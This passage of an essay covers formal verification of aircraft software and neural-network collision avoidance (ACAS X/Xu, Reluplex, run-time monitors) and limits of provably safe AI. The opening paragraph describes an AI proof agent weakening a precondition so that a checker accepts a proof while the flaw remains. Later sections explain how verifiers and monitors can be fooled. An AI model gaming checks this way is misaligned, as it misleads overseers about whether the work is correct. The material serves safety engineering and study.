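AI can make this bottleneck worse if its only goal is a successful proof. Suppose an agent has to prove the unguarded rate limiter correct for all 16-bit inputs and fails, because a command of 32,767 drives the surface past its limit. The agent could add the guard, or it could add the precondition −300 ≤ cmd ≤ 300. With the precondition, the checker would accept the proof, but the attack would still work. A reviewer who looks only for the checker's approval would miss this. Companies should treat any change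 to a precondition as a change to the requirements and have a person approve it.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a theoretical reason for caution. They distinguish between an AI model that only has to prove a theorem people have already translated correctly into Lean and one that must also translate the statements from ordinary language without changing their meaning. They argue that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no computer can solve in general. When the model does the translation, a successful check in Lean therefore guarantees nothing about the original text.

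This is a good argument against letting a model translate an aircraft's requirements unsupervised, but it concerns ordinary language in general. Finding all run-time errors without false alarms is also impossible in general, and Astrée's developers worked around that by concentrating on one kind of program. Engineers could similarly write requirements in a restricted language that leaves little room for ambiguity, as Airbus does for its low-level requirements.

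Cheaper proofs also make it easier to test a specification. Tolmach and Klaus mention that Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, asked a model to formalise one of the company's programs and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that this does not show the program is now correct.

An aircraft maker could also have an AI agent write deliberately bad programs that still satisfy a contract. For the rate limiter's first contract, the agent would soon submit the function that always returns `prev`, and an engineer would see the gap at once. Before AI, few companies could have afforded to prove dozens of useless programs to find the gaps in a contract.

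## Can the same guarantees be given for aircraft functions that use neural networks?

A neural network computes its output from thousands of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusts until the network reproduces a set of examples. Nobody writes low-level requirements for the weights, so engineers cannot prove a network correct one function at a time, as Airbus does with its C code. Collision avoidance is the best-studied case in aviation, because researchers have analysed versions with and without networks.

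### A table of advice

The FAA developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS II. Its advice to pilots comes from a table of scores, which a program calculated in advance from a model of how encounters between aircraft unfold. The scoring applies a large penalty for a near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty for an alert. On board, the system interpolates between table entries and picks the advisory with the best score.

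The scores balance safety against avoiding needless alerts, so the best-scoring advice may not be safe. The table also divides the possible encounters into about 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore worked out when each advisory is safe independently of the table, then compared the results with it.

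Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards with at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft has reached the required rate, its height gain after t seconds is at least

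25t − 25²/(2 × 8.04) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

This reaches 100 feet after about 5.55 seconds. The aircraft must still be 500 feet apart at that moment, so the climb has to start when they are at least 500 + 800 × 5.55 ≈ 4,940 feet apart. A pilot who takes five seconds to react needs another 4,000 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues generalised this reasoning to all the standard advisories for a single intruder, the other aircraft. They proved the result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. In outline, the theorem is

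safe start ⟹ [(new advisory that passes the safety test, or no change; pilot's response; flight)*] no near collision

The star means that the sequence may repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the conclusion holds for every way the sequence can run. The proof assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the pilot obeys within a set delay.

The researchers then tested a development version of the table at 648 billion points, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The table's advice failed the test at roughly 15 billion of these points, even though another advisory would have passed. Many of these cases were harmless, because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. Under a second theorem, which allows for one correction, between 32 million and 899 million failures remained, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

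In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher, descending at 25 feet per second, and the two will meet in 20 seconds. Without any advice, the first aircraft climbs 660 feet, the intruder descends 500, and they pass 560 feet apart. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at a quarter of gravity gains only about 68 feet, which leaves a gap of

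600 − 68 − 500 = 32 feet

Unless the system corrects itself in time, its advice causes a near collision that would not have happened otherwise. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already fixing it. The comparison covered only the points stored in the table, so the guarantee does not extend to values interpolated between them.

Assuming that the intruder flies straight is reasonable for most encounters, but not for one with a hostile pilot. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, instead modelled the encounter as a two-player game. They proved that, from suitable starting positions, the protected aircraft can always avoid a collision whatever the intruder does, provided the intruder's acceleration stays within a limit. They needed the limit because escape from a more agile aircraft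 cannot be guaranteed. They aimed to cover confused pilots, but the theorem also covers malicious ones. It still assumes that the intruder exists and is where the sensors place it, and an attacker can make that assumption false by forging radio replies.

### From the table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to carry on. Its table needed over 2 gigabytes, more than its developers thought certified avionics could hold. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the compressed system performed as well as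 the original table in simulations.

Simulations only sample the possible encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties of the networks for every input in a given range. Each network has 300 rectified linear units. A unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer to get a number b, and outputs

f = max(0, b)

If it were known for every unit whether b was positive, the whole network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method usually solves quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

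Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, puts off choosing between the two cases for as long as it can. For example, suppose a unit has b = x − 3, and the solver must find whether any x between 0 and 5 makes f at least 1. It first treats b and f as unrelated and sets f to 1, with x at 0 and b at −3. These values break the rule f = max(0, b), so the solver raises b to 1, which requires x = 4. This x is within the range, so the solver has found an answer without considering the two cases separately.

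If x can be at most 3.5, the repair fails, and after several attempts the solver splits the problem into two cases. If b is positive, f equals b and is at most 0.5; otherwise, f is 0. Since f is below 1 in both cases, the solver has proved that no allowed x makes the output reach 1. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved on 42 networks that the system never advises carrying on when an intruder is directly ahead under specified conditions. Another property, about the score for carrying on when a slower intruder is far away, was proved on 41 networks, but the checks timed out on four. Checking that property took about 110 hours of computing. The researchers also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table's, and they planned to retrain that network.

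Network verifiers have since become much faster. Leading tools now take seconds or minutes to settle ACAS Xu questions that took Reluplex hours. Researchers compare the tools on equal-cost hardware in an annual competition, which has been held seven times (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A team led by Huan Zhang had won four times in a row by 2024, according to *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The competition has included image classifiers with over 100 million weights, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. For such classifiers, though, the tools typically prove only that very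 small changes to a particular image don't change the answer.

### Proved properties and unsafe flights

The Reluplex properties concern one piece of advice at a time, while a collision depends on a sequence of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from near collisions to find which earlier positions could lead to them.

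They usually found an unsafe flight in less than a minute. In one case, the protected aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turned it back. They proved that a version with rounded inputs was safe for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the protected aircraft and 185 for the intruder. When the intruder could fly at any permitted speed, their proof succeeded only when the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a small part of its permitted range of 100 to 1,200.

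Random testing rarely finds the unsafe flights. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, and 0.07 when the aircraft started at different altitudes. Without an attacker, such an encounter would happen only by chance, but an attacker with the networks could search for one as Bak and Tran did, and then fly an aircraft along the required path.

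*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks directly with the tables. The networks gave the same advice as the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the states where no turn is needed, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of the states where a turn is needed. A different answer is not always dangerous, since a strong left turn may work as well as a weak one. But no turn is needed in most states, so average accuracy is higher than accuracy in the states where a turn is needed.

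Boniol and colleagues propose a binary decision diagram, which reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions and stores identical branches only once.

| Form of the advice | Memory for one of the five tables | Same advice as the table? |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | – |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | Often not, when a turn is needed |
| Networks with stored corrections | At least 65 MB | Yes |
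| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | Yes, with a single intruder |

The diagram was also faster than the networks on average. It cannot yet combine advice about several intruders because it stores only the best advisory, not the scores, but it still weakens the case for using a network here.

Four of the ten Reluplex properties failed on at least one of the original tables, and Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the correct specification. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Katz and colleagues had checked some of these properties on only one network, and one of the properties concerns a score, which the diagrams do not contain. The question is still fair, since a network that copied the table perfectly would also copy its unsafe advice.

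Other functions have no such table. A network that finds the runway in a camera image must work despite rain, glare and unfamiliar markings, and nobody can express "this picture contains a runway" as a set of inequalities on pixel values. Engineers can prove that the network's output is stable under small changes to the image, but they can't prove that it is correct.

### Breaking a network that a tool had proved robust

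Even a proof of stability can fail against an attacker who looks for gaps in it. Most network verifiers assume that the network uses exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, and the order in which these are added can change the result. With 32-bit numbers, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Two programs running the same network can therefore give different answers when two scores are almost equal.

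Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack networks that classify small images. They took images for which a verifier had proved the answer stable and dimmed each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to changing the answer, and added random noise of about two ten-millionths to the pixels until rounding changed it. They tested 64 images on five common implementations of a network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input that broke the supposed guarantee, and each implementation failed at least once.

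An ordinary photograph would almost never fall so close to a tie, so this flaw is a negligible source of accidents, but an attacker can deliberately construct an image that does. Jia and Rinard also considered an attacker who supplies the network, and they built a network that a second, more cautious verifier wrongly certified. An aircraft maker that buys a trained network from a supplier would face this risk.

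Jia and Rinard reject the idea of proving the property for a slightly larger change than necessary, because nobody knows how large the margin has to be. A verifier can instead include safe limits on rounding error, much as Astrée and Fluctuat do for ordinary flight software, but the proof then applies only to a particular way of running the network. Another option is to restrict the weights and intermediate values to coarse steps, so that the program can round away any error.

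Bak and Tran's method avoids most of the difficulty by rounding the inputs to a finite grid and running the network on each grid point. The result holds as long as the aircraft's computer gives the same answers as the one used for the proof. Other verifiers can still be misled. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier tested.

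Katz and colleagues had acknowledged that Reluplex's soundness was not guaranteed because it used floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard did not test the ACAS Xu networks. The attack would be difficult in flight because nobody can place an aircraft to within a ten-millionth of its measured position, and forging the position would be much easier.

### A proved monitor around an unproved network

Engineers can also prove the software around the network instead of the network itself, an approach called run-time assurance. As in Rushby's two-channel example, a monitor checks the commands from a complex component, here the network, and starts a simple fallback when a command might be unsafe. Let S be the set of states from which engineers have proved that the fallback avoids a collision. The monitor lets a command through only if every state the aircraft could reach before the next check is also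 in S. If the flight starts in S, the fallback can always avoid a collision, whatever commands the network produces.

In the climbing example, suppose the fallback starts the climb automatically and without delay. It needs 4,940 feet. If the monitor checks once a second, the aircraft may come 800 feet closer between checks, so the monitor must act at 5,740 feet. If the sensors can also overstate the distance by 300 feet, the monitor must act at 6,040 feet.

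The critical assumption is now the size of the sensor error. An attacker who makes the intruder appear 1,000 feet farther away than it is can delay the switch until the true distance is 4,240 feet, which is too late. The attacker does not need to attack the network, and a better proof of the monitor would not prevent this. The monitor should therefore take its measurements from a source that an attacker cannot influence through the same channel as the network's inputs.

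The monitor's code must also be correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for Copilot, a language in which NASA writes monitors for experimental drones and rovers. After Copilot translates a monitor into C, the tool tries to prove that both versions respond identically to every sequence of inputs. The tool took just under a year to build and exposed several bugs in Copilot, including one that gave the sign of zero as 1. The proof doesn't show that the monitor checks the right condition, or that the fallback works.

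Run-time assurance is probably the most practical way to use a neural network in a critical function soon, because engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback with methods that authorities already accept. It suits collision avoidance, where a simple climb or turn is often an adequate fallback. It is harder to apply during a landing in fog, when the aircraft may have no safe manoeuvre left by the time the monitor detects a problem.

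### Standards for machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C is poorly suited to neural networks. The code that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications and maximums, and a few tests can execute all of it. Full structural coverage therefore reveals almost nothing about the network's behaviour, which depends on weights that nobody can trace to a requirement.

The European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE formed a joint group in 2019 to write a standard for this problem. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was still a draft in late 2025. It concentrates on models that developers train on the ground and freeze before certification, and it treats the training data as something to specify and verify.

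EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out "learning assurance", which covers the data, the training and the finished model. It deals with AI that assists people or works alongside them and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first rules on trustworthy AI in aviation. The agency has also examined formal methods with Collins Aerospace, using a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. This function is much less critical than steering an aircraft and seems a sensible place to start.

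### Flight control as a precedent for safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems in general. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that building AI to meet formally specified requirements is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a guarantee would need a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the model.

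The ACAS X proofs use the equations of motion as the world model, KeYmaera X as the verifier, and a specification that requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet vertically.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that this extends to the dangers people fear most from AI. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. To prove that a system won't harm people, the model might have to include human biology or the behaviour of a society, and nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models will be imperfect, and their framework allows for uncertainty and for guarantees that limit the probability of harm without ruling it out.

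The disagreement is largely about how much of the world a useful model has to contain, and flight control is an unusually favourable case.

| | Flight control | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Measured quantities with known ranges | Almost any text, image or file |
| Effects | Motion that follows known equations | Actions by people and other software |
| Requirement | Limits on distance, angle or speed | Avoiding harm, with no agreed formal definition |
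| Program | A fixed loop that engineers can trace to requirements | Billions of learned weights |
| Updates | Rare, with new verification each time | Frequent |
| Fallback | Often a simple, proved manoeuvre | Stopping, which may not undo the damage |

AI-written proofs may soon make the verifier easy to supply, but they do not supply the other two parts. A capable AI also makes errors in the world model more dangerous. If it searches many plans for one that achieves its goal and passes the verifier, it will tend to find plans that pass only because the model is wrong, much as Jia and Rinard's search found images that passed only because the arithmetic was wrong. This can happen even if the AI is not malicious. Uncertainty estimates based on ordinary situations would then be too optimistic, for the same reason that sensor failure rates do not measure the risk of attack.

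Dickson's objection is therefore convincing against broad promises such as "this system will not harm anyone", but less so against narrow ones. Engineers can prove, without a model of human biology, that an AI system cannot read a certain file or cannot operate a machine without an authorised signature. DARPA's helicopter relied on guarantees of this type, but it also needed a geofence against false targets sent over a permitted channel. Boeing could build the geofence because a safe position is easy to define. Nobody has an equally precise definition of a safe message for an AI system whose permitted channel is conversation with people.
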